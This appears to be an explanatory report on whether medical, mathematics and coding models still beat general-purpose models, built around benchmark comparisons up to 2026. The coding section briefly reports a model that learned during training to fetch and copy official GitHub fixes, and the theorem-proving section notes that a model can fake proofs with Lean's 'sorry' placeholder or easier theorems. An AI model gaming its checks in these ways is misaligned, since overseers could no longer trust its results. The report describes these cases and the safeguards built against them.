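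Domain tuning can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues tested four medical versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval, a set of requests with checkable conditions such as a word limit. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 37.7, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 55.3, and the version trained with both scored 48.8. The fourth version, OnePO, scored 54.2. These scores show which medical training preserved this ability best, but not how much was lost, because the test did not include a generally tuned version.

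A model that doesn't follow instructions can lose marks for medically correct answers. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Medmarks* that small models and medically tuned ones were especially prone to this. When asked for a letter, they would give the correct answer in another form, and a simple grading program would mark it wrong. The MedGemma models' apparent dependence on answer choices may be a related problem.

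*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) found that medical tuning can bias a model's judgement. It compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's generally tuned model, with UltraMedical, a version with further medical tuning. When choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. When judging whether a term in a clinical note was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. The medical model leaned towards calling terms jargon. Of the 368 terms it got wrong and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon.

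Keng and Sun could close the gap by adjusting the weight of the model's internal components without retraining them. This suggests that medical tuning had made the model too likely to answer "jargon" but had not erased its information about the terms.

The test may exaggerate the harm, though. Medical experts had marked every term in the source dataset as hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one. Some of the terms counted as UltraMedical's errors may therefore be hard for patients.

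### Medical models against their bases in 2024

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made the most careful early comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They tested seven medical language models against the models they were adapted from on 13 sets of medical questions. For each model and question set, they tried 110 prompts, combining 11 layouts with 10 choices of three worked examples, and kept the prompt that worked best on separate questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and counted a win or loss for the medical model only if that interval excluded zero. All other results counted as ties.

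With three worked examples in the prompt (the 3-shot setting), the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral 7B won more often than it lost both with and without the examples, and it and its base model both scored poorly. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on PubMed articles. Jeong and colleagues note that the training data for general models often already includes PubMed, so this extra pretraining may have repeated text the base models had already seen.

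Many of the medical models' losses seem to have come from the form of their answers rather than from weaker medical ability. The grading program searched each model's text for the right option and counted ambiguous answers as wrong. In a second run, the researchers allowed the models to output only the answer letters. The medical models then lost only about 15% of the 3-shot comparisons and tied about 74%, but their share of wins hardly changed.

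*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to clinical notes because exam questions are a narrow test. It compared ten medical models with their base models on tasks such as working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for. With three worked examples in the prompt (3-shot), the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. There were only 30 comparisons, because most notes in the other datasets were too long to fit in the prompt with the examples.

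Without worked examples, two medical models built on Llama 2 70B did far better on the notes than their base model. Clinical-Camel won 87.5% of its comparisons and Med42-v1 won 75%, and neither lost any. But Llama 2 70B was a raw pretrained model, while the training data for both medical models included conversations. Much of their advantage may have come simply from learning to answer questions. When the prompt included worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons, although Med42-v1 still won two of its three.

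The extended study tested whether medical pretraining might still be a better starting point for further training by fine-tuning both models in each pair on each dataset. After this fine-tuning, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

### How a shared prompt can create a gain

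Giving two models the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other. If researchers choose the prompt that works best for the medical model and give it to both, the general model may perform well below its best.

Clinical-Camel shows how much the choice of prompt can matter. On 3-shot knowledge questions, when each model used the prompt chosen for it, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons with Llama 2 70B and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. The differences between the prompts were trivial. On one test, apart from the choice of worked examples, Clinical-Camel's best prompt had asterisks around the word "Question" and Llama's had hash marks in front of it.

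Ignoring ties inflates the result further. In the 2024 study, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons without worked examples. If the researchers had chosen prompts only for the medical models and counted every difference in accuracy as a win or a loss, the figure would have been 70.5%. Part of this increase comes from ignoring ties, because two equally good models would then each win about half the time. A developer could have published the 70.5% without falsifying anything. The extended study found that no developer of the medical models it examined had both compared the model with its base and tested the difference for statistical significance.

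### Medical models in 2026

Medmarks is a much larger comparison, with 61 models on 30 benchmarks. A program can check the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, and LLM judges grade the rest, which are open-ended. Warner and colleagues give each model a win rate, a weighted average of how often it does better than the other models. On the checkable benchmarks, the average win rate rises with size, from 0.373 for the group they call tiny to 0.455 for small, 0.502 for medium and 0.546 for large models. The leading companies' closed models average 0.645.

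The next table compares the medical models with their bases on the checkable benchmarks.

| General model | Medical model | General model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

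The two MedGemma pairs are the best evidence that medical tuning helped. The Baichuan-M2 pair is confounded because Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and Qwen 2.5 32B does not. Training a model to reason usually raises its Medmarks score without any medical tuning, so reasoning could account for the whole gain. The AntAngelMed result is also uncertain. The paper's text gives the figures above, but one of its tables lists 0.487 for Ling Flash and 0.489 for AntAngelMed, which would make the gain negligible.

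Baichuan-M3 and its base are both reasoning models, so that comparison is fairer. The medical model scores very slightly lower on benchmarks with checkable answers but clearly higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). A hospital that wanted help writing explanations could reasonably choose the medical model, while one that wanted the right diagnostic code could reasonably choose the base.

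The ranking of general models can also change with the type of benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on the checkable benchmarks, but came eighth of the twelve models that Warner and colleagues also ran on the open-ended ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places on the open-ended benchmarks, where an OpenAI model was a judge on almost every task. Bias towards models from the judge's own company could explain this, but not obviously, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the second judge on many of the tasks.

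The choice of base model often matters more than medical tuning. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model, has a win rate of 0.483 on the checkable benchmarks, higher than both MedGemma 4B and the much larger Gemma 3 27B. Its lead of 0.105 over MedGemma 4B is nearly twice what MedGemma gained from its medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Medical tuning raised the scores of MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1 8B by about 17% and 20% relative to their bases, but Qwen3 8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average of all.

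### Medical models on questions about dementia

*ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. It combines 1,352 clinical questions from existing benchmarks with 149 new ones about daily care, such as what to do when a person with dementia breaks eye contact. On the clinical questions, medical models mostly did better than general models of similar size. For example, Hulu-Med 4B scored 84.8%, while the general Qwen3 4B scored 70.0%.

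There were clear exceptions. The older BioMistral 7B came last of all 33 models, with 46.8%, and Clinical-Camel 70B, also an older model, scored 65.0%, less than Qwen3 4B. Medical tuning made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 family. The general Llama 3.1 70B had the best score of any model, at 93.3%, and the medically tuned Meditron3 70B got three fewer questions right.

On the caregiving questions, medical models had no clear advantage. Meditron3 scored 89.9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on common sense, and that medical training data contains little about daily care.

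Contamination is a serious concern for the clinical questions. About 85% of them come from MedMCQA, and the researchers searched all of that dataset, including the part that developers use for training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.8% on the MedMCQA questions, almost level with GPT-5.2 (89.8%), but on the 98 questions from MedQA it scored 69.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 88.8%. Llama 3.1 had probably already seen many of the MedMCQA questions. If so, the near-tie between Llama 3.1 70B and Meditron3 is weak evidence about the effect of medical tuning, because both models would have been trained on the answers beforehand.

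### One base with general and medical tuning

Most of these studies compare a general model with a version given additional medical training, so the medical model has had more training overall. Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving medical training to Qwen3 8B Base, a raw pretrained model, and also testing Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba made from the same base with general tuning. The table includes HealthBench, in which a judge grades answers to health conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and a Professional version based on clinicians' own tasks. The other three tests are multiple-choice, and MedXpertQA is the hardest.

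| Training after pretraining | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | MedBullets | MMLU-Pro (medical) | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| General (Qwen3 8B) | 45.9 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 78.5 | 18.8 |
| Medical, reinforcement learning only | 59.8 | 32.0 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| Medical, fine-tuning then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 35.8 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 22.5 |
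| Medical, OnePO | 67.2 | 37.1 | 65.2 | 82.0 | 25.9 |

The best medical version, trained on only 20,000 examples, beat the general-purpose Qwen3 8B on every test. It led by 21.3 points on HealthBench and by 3.5 to 8.6 points on the three multiple-choice tests. But medical tuning is not always better, since the version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored lower than Qwen3 8B on two of the multiple-choice tests.

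The medical version learned from reference answers by DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model. When the researchers used Qwen3 8B's own answers instead, the medical version still scored 66.0 on HealthBench, 20 points more than Qwen3 8B itself, so the larger model's answers do not explain the lead.

The HealthBench lead probably overstates the gain in medical skill. The researchers' training rubrics follow HealthBench's format. They also used examples labelled by GPT-4.1, which also graded HealthBench, to train the judge that assigned rewards. The medical model was therefore trained to score well with a judge that closely imitated the test's grader. A different model, GPT-5.4, graded the Professional version, where the lead was 15.6 points.

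Chen and colleagues then applied the method with more data to larger or newer general models. Medical tuning raised the score of the mid-sized Qwen3.8 27B from 33.3 to 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a test of written answers graded against a rubric. That put it ahead of OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.5. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard questions with one right answer each, tuning raised its score from 40.8 to 48.1, still far below GPT-6 Astra's 64.4.

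The new 9-billion-parameter model and the older 8-billion-parameter model in the table both scored 67.2 on HealthBench, but on the Professional version the new model scored 68.3 and the older one 37.1. The Professional version penalises long answers, so the extra training may have helped the new model give shorter answers as much as it improved its medical knowledge.

### Evidence from outside medicine

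Few researchers have compared general and domain tuning on one base in other fields. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes close. It compares FitOne, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for sports and fitness, with the general Qwen3 8B on six subjects from professional certification exams. Without tuning for individual subjects, FitOne beat a Qwen3 8B fine-tuned for each subject on all six, and fine-tuning FitOne in the same way raised scores further. In this case, broad training in the field helped more than fine-tuning on each subject. However, FitOne's own developers reported the result, and developers of general models have had little reason to prioritise fitness.

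In law, Chen and colleagues raised a raw 4-billion-parameter model's LawBench score from 41.8 to 67.4. They did not compare the tuned model with a generally tuned version, so some of the 25.6-point gain may come from learning to answer questions. Li and colleagues started from a general model, so their results for finance and law are more informative, but they cover only one dataset in each field.

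*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that gains from tuning a model in one field carry over poorly to others. It also compared the "tuning vector" for each field, which is the change that tuning makes to each of the model's parameters, and found that the vectors for different fields point in largely unrelated directions.

### Why the results changed after 2024

Medical tuning should add less as base models improve, so better base models cannot explain why it now looks more useful. In Jeong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, medical models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2. Qwen3's strong results without medical tuning also suggest that better base models gain less from it.

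Changes in tuning are a more likely cause. Many of the 2024 models had mainly been given more training on PubMed text, whereas the HuatuoGPT-3 models were trained to answer questions, with rewards for good answers. Continued pretraining can still help when the base model's training data included little of the relevant text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained general models on German medical text, which is much scarcer than English medical text, and then merged models by combining their parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model rose about 3.5-fold, although its initial win rate may have been very low.

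This extra knowledge matters less when a model can look things up. *MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. LLM judges rated MedGemma's conclusions above Gemma's when both models worked from memory. When both were given source material, neither the LLM judges nor human experts found a significant difference.

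Grading has also become more lenient for medical models. Warner and colleagues wrote a grading program that accepts a right answer in several forms, so a medical model loses fewer marks for ignoring the requested format. They also used the same prompt for every model on a given benchmark, instead of choosing the best prompt for each model. That is less biased than choosing prompts to suit the medical models, but it could still favour either the medical or the general models. MedGemma's lead over Gemma is small enough that different prompts might shrink or remove it. Jeong and colleagues' procedure, which chooses prompts separately for each model and counts ties, would show how much of the lead comes from better tuning.

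## Do specialised mathematics models still beat general-purpose ones?

Small mathematics models can still match much larger general-purpose models on competition problems with short answers. On research problems, general-purpose models now lead, often inside software that calls the model many times. Computers can check an unusually large share of mathematical work. This automatic checking first helped developers train small specialist models cheaply, and then helped the largest companies train much stronger models in the same way.

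### From Minerva to small specialists

In 2022 the best mathematics model, Minerva, was also one of the largest language models. Google made it by continuing to pretrain its general model PaLM on technical text. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2022), this text contained 38.5 billion tokens from research papers and mathematical web pages.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that the largest of Minerva's three versions did best, although it trained on the fewest extra tokens. The version with 540 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, while the one with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 164 billion, repeating much of the text several times. By the 6ND rule, the largest version still used about ten times as much compute in this stage as the smallest (8.4 × 10^22 operations against 8.5 × 10^21), so its better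 results reflect more compute as well as more parameters.

Open-weight models then caught up with far larger ones. Llemma, DeepSeekMath 7B and Qwen2.5-Math were trained on more carefully selected mathematical text, and the last two also used reinforcement learning.

### Why automatic checking suits small models

A small team can afford to train a small model extensively in mathematics because answers are cheap to check. Every answer in the AIME, a US school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly and the model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. In medicine, developers often need doctors to write rubrics and an LLM judge to apply them.

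Researchers at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, did this with VibeThinker-1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a training cost of $7,800. That does not cover pretraining the base model, which came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family and had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. The table compares VibeThinker with its base model and with the first version of DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose reasoning model. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

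| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, aiming for variety more than accuracy. They saved copies of the model during training and tested each on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject, they kept the copy most likely to find at least one right answer in several tries, then averaged the parameters of the four copies.

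Variety mattered because the next stage, reinforcement learning, can only build on right answers that the model already finds occasionally. Each attempt at a problem gets an advantage of (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Xu and colleagues therefore gave most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time.

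The wins over R1 are less impressive than the 400-fold difference in size suggests. Each test has only 30 problems, so VibeThinker's lead is less than one problem on AIME 2024 and between two and three on HMMT. R1 was also ten months older. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a general-purpose model closer in age to VibeThinker, scored 72.1 on AIME 2025 at its medium reasoning setting. VibeThinker scored slightly higher with about a fourteenth of the parameters, so specialisation did greatly reduce the model size needed for this kind of problem.

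### Competition scores and knowledge scores

VibeThinker-1.5B did much worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It scored 46.7, where guessing would give 25. Xu and colleagues say it trails larger models on knowledge by 20 to 40 points.

They also note that developers of large general models had used plenty of mathematics in reinforcement learning. VibeThinker's training differed mainly in leaving out other subjects. Its developers devoted the small model's limited capacity to mathematics and code, and accepted that it would know little else.

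*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a larger successor that complicates this account. It reports scores of 96.7 on AIME 2025, 97.1 on AIME 2026 and 95.4 on HMMT 2025 with an add-on method called CLR. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 70.2 without CLR and 72.9 with it, still clearly behind the strongest large models but over 23 points above the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Doubling a model's size added only about 5 points in Li's tests of obscure facts, so although GPQA-Diamond is a different test, most of the gain probably came from better reasoning rather than extra room for facts. A low score on a "knowledge" test can therefore partly reflect weak reasoning, which a small model can improve with training.

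### How general-purpose models caught up

Small developers can't keep this kind of training to themselves, because anyone can train on competition problems with known answers. A hospital, by contrast, may own records that no AI company can use. Larger models may also learn more from hard problems. If a small model fails all eight attempts at a problem and a large one succeeds once, only the large one learns from that problem.

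General-purpose models' scores on FrontierMath rose very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, runs this benchmark of original problems by mathematicians, the hardest of which, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. Models can run Python while they work and must submit a short program that returns the answer. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems, a record at the time (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

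Part of the final jump comes from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, which leaves 43. The faulty problems had probably lowered earlier scores. Two of the 43 are public and do not count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 correct out of 41.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems, so contamination could have inflated its models' scores. The GPT-5.4 Pro result is some evidence against this. The model solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it did not. If the model had memorised answers, one would expect it to do better on the first group.

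### What formal provers do

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and most research problems require a proof. Formal provers write proofs in a programming language, usually Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) gives a simple example, the theorem that n + m = m + n for any natural numbers n and m. The prover receives this statement in Lean and has to supply the proof, which here can apply a result called `Nat.add_comm` from Lean's library. Lean then checks the proof against the statement. If a step is invalid, Lean rejects the proof and reports the error.

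A careless test can still credit a model with a theorem it hasn't proved, because Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and a model might also change the theorem to an easier one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a separate program that accepts a proof only if it proves the original statement, uses no assumptions beyond Lean's standard three, and passes again in a clean copy of Lean. Even then, a person has to check that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended.

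Specialist provers search for proofs in two main ways. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and Aristotle build a proof line by line, exploring different next steps. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover write whole proofs and then submit them to Lean. DeepSeek trained its prover partly by splitting hard theorems into smaller ones and learning from the parts it could prove. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to repair proofs using Lean's error messages, and it beat DeepSeek's prover with about a twentieth of the parameters.

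### Specialist provers against Claude

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a general-purpose model could get without extra training on Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a proof, Lean checked it, and Claude used the errors to revise it, for up to 50 rounds. Claude kept notes on what had failed and could search Lean's library and the web. Another model checked the finished proof for cheating.

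The next table compares this system, AxProverBase, with specialist provers. PutnamBench contains problems from a US university competition, LeanCat covers category theory, and FATE-H and FATE-X contain advanced algebra. The figures are percentages of theorems proved, with the number of separate attempts in brackets where the paper gives one. One attempt by AxProverBase includes all 50 rounds.

| System | PutnamBench | LeanCat | FATE-H | FATE-X |
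|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1 (1,024) | 9.0 (32) | 3.0 (64) | 0.0 (64) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0 (184) | 5.0 (32) | 2.0 (64) | 0.0 (64) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9 | not given | 80.0 | 33.0 |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7 (1) | 59.0 (1) | 66.0 (1) | 24.0 (1) |

Claude's large lead over the first two provers comes mostly from the loop. Without it, Claude and the other general models tested proved only around 5% of a sample of 100 PutnamBench theorems, with 20 attempts each. On LeanCat, Claude alone proved 12% in four attempts, against 59% with the loop. Requena and colleagues did not put a specialist prover into the same loop, so the table does not show whether Lean training would still help there. The other provers' figures also come from earlier papers that used different budgets. Web search may have helped Claude find published solutions to old Putnam problems,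 although the search tools added much less than the loop and the notes.

Seed-Prover 1.5, the only specialist in the table that beat Claude, is also hard to judge because of the amount of computing it used. Its developers allowed ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem, while AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem. Hilbert, which combines informal reasoning with a specialist model that writes Lean proofs, proved 55.9% of PutnamBench in one attempt. That was about the same as AxProverBase, but Hilbert needed roughly a hundred times as many tokens. By early 2026, a general model in a simple loop was therefore probably the better choice for someone with a fixed budget, while a developer who wanted the highest score had reason to train a specialist.

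General models differed widely in how well they used the loop. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Attempts to load parts of Lean's library that did not exist or came from an old version caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A specialist prover can make the same errors when the library changes, unless its developers keep retraining it.

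Small provers also struggle to find the earlier results that a proof needs. When *TheoremBench* (2026) supplied these results as explicit assumptions, the scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B and Goedel-Prover-V2 8B rose strongly. Kimina-Prover 8B gained a little, and an older Goedel prover without reasoning training hardly improved. So some of the small provers' failures come from poor knowledge of the library of existing results, and improving their search might be cheaper than making them larger.

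### Which models lead on research problems

The best recent results on unsolved problems come from general-purpose models. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five general models one attempt to prove or disprove each in Lean, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. The study included no specialist prover, so it does not show that general models would beat one at the same price.

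Requiring proofs in Lean makes the task much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the English version could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

By the end of October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI used an internal frontier model for these proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

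First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, asked for ordinary written proofs instead. In October 2026 it gave five systems 24 hours to work on ten problems, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, over fifty times as much and more than many university departments could afford routinely. Much of the specialisation at the frontier now consists of adding software like this around a general model without changing the model's parameters.

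A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight general model, solved none of the ten, at a cost of about $2,000. Reviewers thought it was generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This was only one system, and Kimi K3 might have done better with different software. But outside developers usually have to build a specialised mathematics model from an open-weight one, so they may start a long way behind the leading models.

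The most famous results of late 2026 also relied on general models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics of certain number systems. *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) credits Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems, according to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (新智元, 2026), so DeepMind did not need a separate prover for that stage.

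OpenAI and DeepMind both used internal models for this work. Either company may have given its model extra mathematical training, so outsiders can't tell exactly how general these models are. Specialists may still lead in formal competition mathematics, where Seed-Prover 1.5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but general models have improved a great deal since that comparison. Aleph Prover led PutnamBench in January 2026, but its developer has not published a detailed description of how it works.

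Even among general-purpose models, the best at mathematics is not necessarily the best at other technical work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into indices of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

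## Do coding models need to be large, or trained mainly on code?

A small, general-purpose model can write a short function. Code-focused training helps a lot with fixing bugs in real software projects, which takes many steps. One code-tuned model with 3 billion active parameters performs nearly as well as open-weight models with ten times as many. The strongest closed models are still far ahead on the longest tasks. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model, sometimes as much as on the model itself.

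### From code models to general models that write code

OpenAI made Codex in 2021 by training a version of GPT-3 further on public Python code. In 2023, BigCode, an open research collaboration, trained StarCoder from scratch, almost entirely on code. The same year, Meta made Code Llama by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on text that was mostly code. Meta reported that the 7-billion-parameter version solved about 34% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, on its first try. The Llama 2 model it was built from solved about 12%, and Llama 2 70B solved about 30%. On this test, further training on code raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did.

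That gain was probably so large because early general models were trained on relatively little code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that most large models now train on code as well as ordinary text. Code, like mathematics, also suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so developers of general-purpose models put a lot of effort into coding. Many coding models are general models with an extra stage of training.

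Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and shares its base model with Qwen3-Next, a general-purpose model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) shows almost no loss of general knowledge from the code training. The coding model scored 87.7 on MMLU and the general one 87.9. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the coding model scored 83.1 and the general one 69.6. The team attributes this gain to reasoning skills that carry over from code to mathematics. But the extra training text also included web pages chosen for mathematics, so part of the gain may come from training on mathematics directly.

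### Writing one function

The next table compares these two models with Qwen3-Coder 480B, the team's previous flagship coding model.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder 480B (35 billion active) | Qwen3-Next, general (3 billion active) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (3 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus: short Python functions | 86.7 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| MultiPL-E: functions in several languages | 88.0 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
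| LiveCodeBench: contest problems | 44.9 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| OJBench: harder contest problems | 15.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Aider Polyglot: editing existing code | 60.4 | 52.9 | 66.2 |

On tests of writing short functions, the general model did slightly better than both coding models. All three scored close to 90, so these tests can no longer show much difference between good models. Code training helped on contest problems and helped most on editing existing code, where it added 13 points. Across all eleven coding tests in the report, the code-tuned model beat the general model from the same family on six and lost on five, including one of the two tests of writing database queries.

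The 480-billion-parameter model scored lower than both smaller ones on contest problems, but it is the oldest of the three. The result shows how much training methods improved, but it is weak evidence about how much size helps when models are trained the same way.

Size seems to matter more for facts about programming, such as what a particular library does. In *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), larger Qwen models generally answered more factual questions correctly, and code-tuned versions had no clear advantage over general ones. This fits Li's distinction between skills and facts.

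### Repairing a real repository

Most professional programming involves changing a large body of existing code, called a repository. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem, searches the files, edits them, and submits its changes, which a grading program tests. The model needs a harness, a program that runs its commands and returns the results.

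The Qwen Team built its training tasks in a similar way. It took fixes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and rebuilt each project as it stood before and after the fix. A script then had to tell the faulty version from the repaired one. The team also planted bugs in working projects, which produced about 800,000 tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to reconnect to GitHub and copy the official fix, so the team had to block commands that combined a repository link with a download tool.

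The table gives the team's results for Qwen3-Coder-Next and five larger or closed models. SWE-bench Pro contains longer repair tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of work at the command line.

| Model | Total and active parameters (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 78.2 | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 and 32 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 49.4 |
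| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 and 37 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 and 32 | 74.2 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 230 and 10 | 74.8 | 40.8 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 and 3 | 70.6 | 42.7 | 36.2 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next scores within 5 points of the other four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. Its gap with Claude Opus 4.5 grows from 7.6 points on that test to 8.9 on SWE-bench Pro and 21.1 on Terminal-Bench. Among the five open-weight models, the rank correlation between total parameters and score is −0.2 on SWE-bench Verified but 0.9 on the other two tests. SWE-bench Verified alone may therefore understate the effect of size, although five models are too few for a firm conclusion and the correlation on SWE-bench Pro drops to 0.4 with a different harness.

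According to the Cursor team, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that frontier models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic's standards, scored 73.3% on the benchmark, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although GPT-5 is clearly stronger on broader tests.

Results for an earlier generation of Qwen models separate the effects of code training and size more clearly. *InCoder-32B* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 45.2 for the general Qwen3 235B, 51.9 for Qwen3-Coder 30B and 67.0 for Qwen3-Coder 480B. The 30B coding model beat a general model almost eight times its size, so code training outweighed a large difference in parameters. The 480B coding model scored 15 points higher than the 30B one, so size still helped among the coding models.

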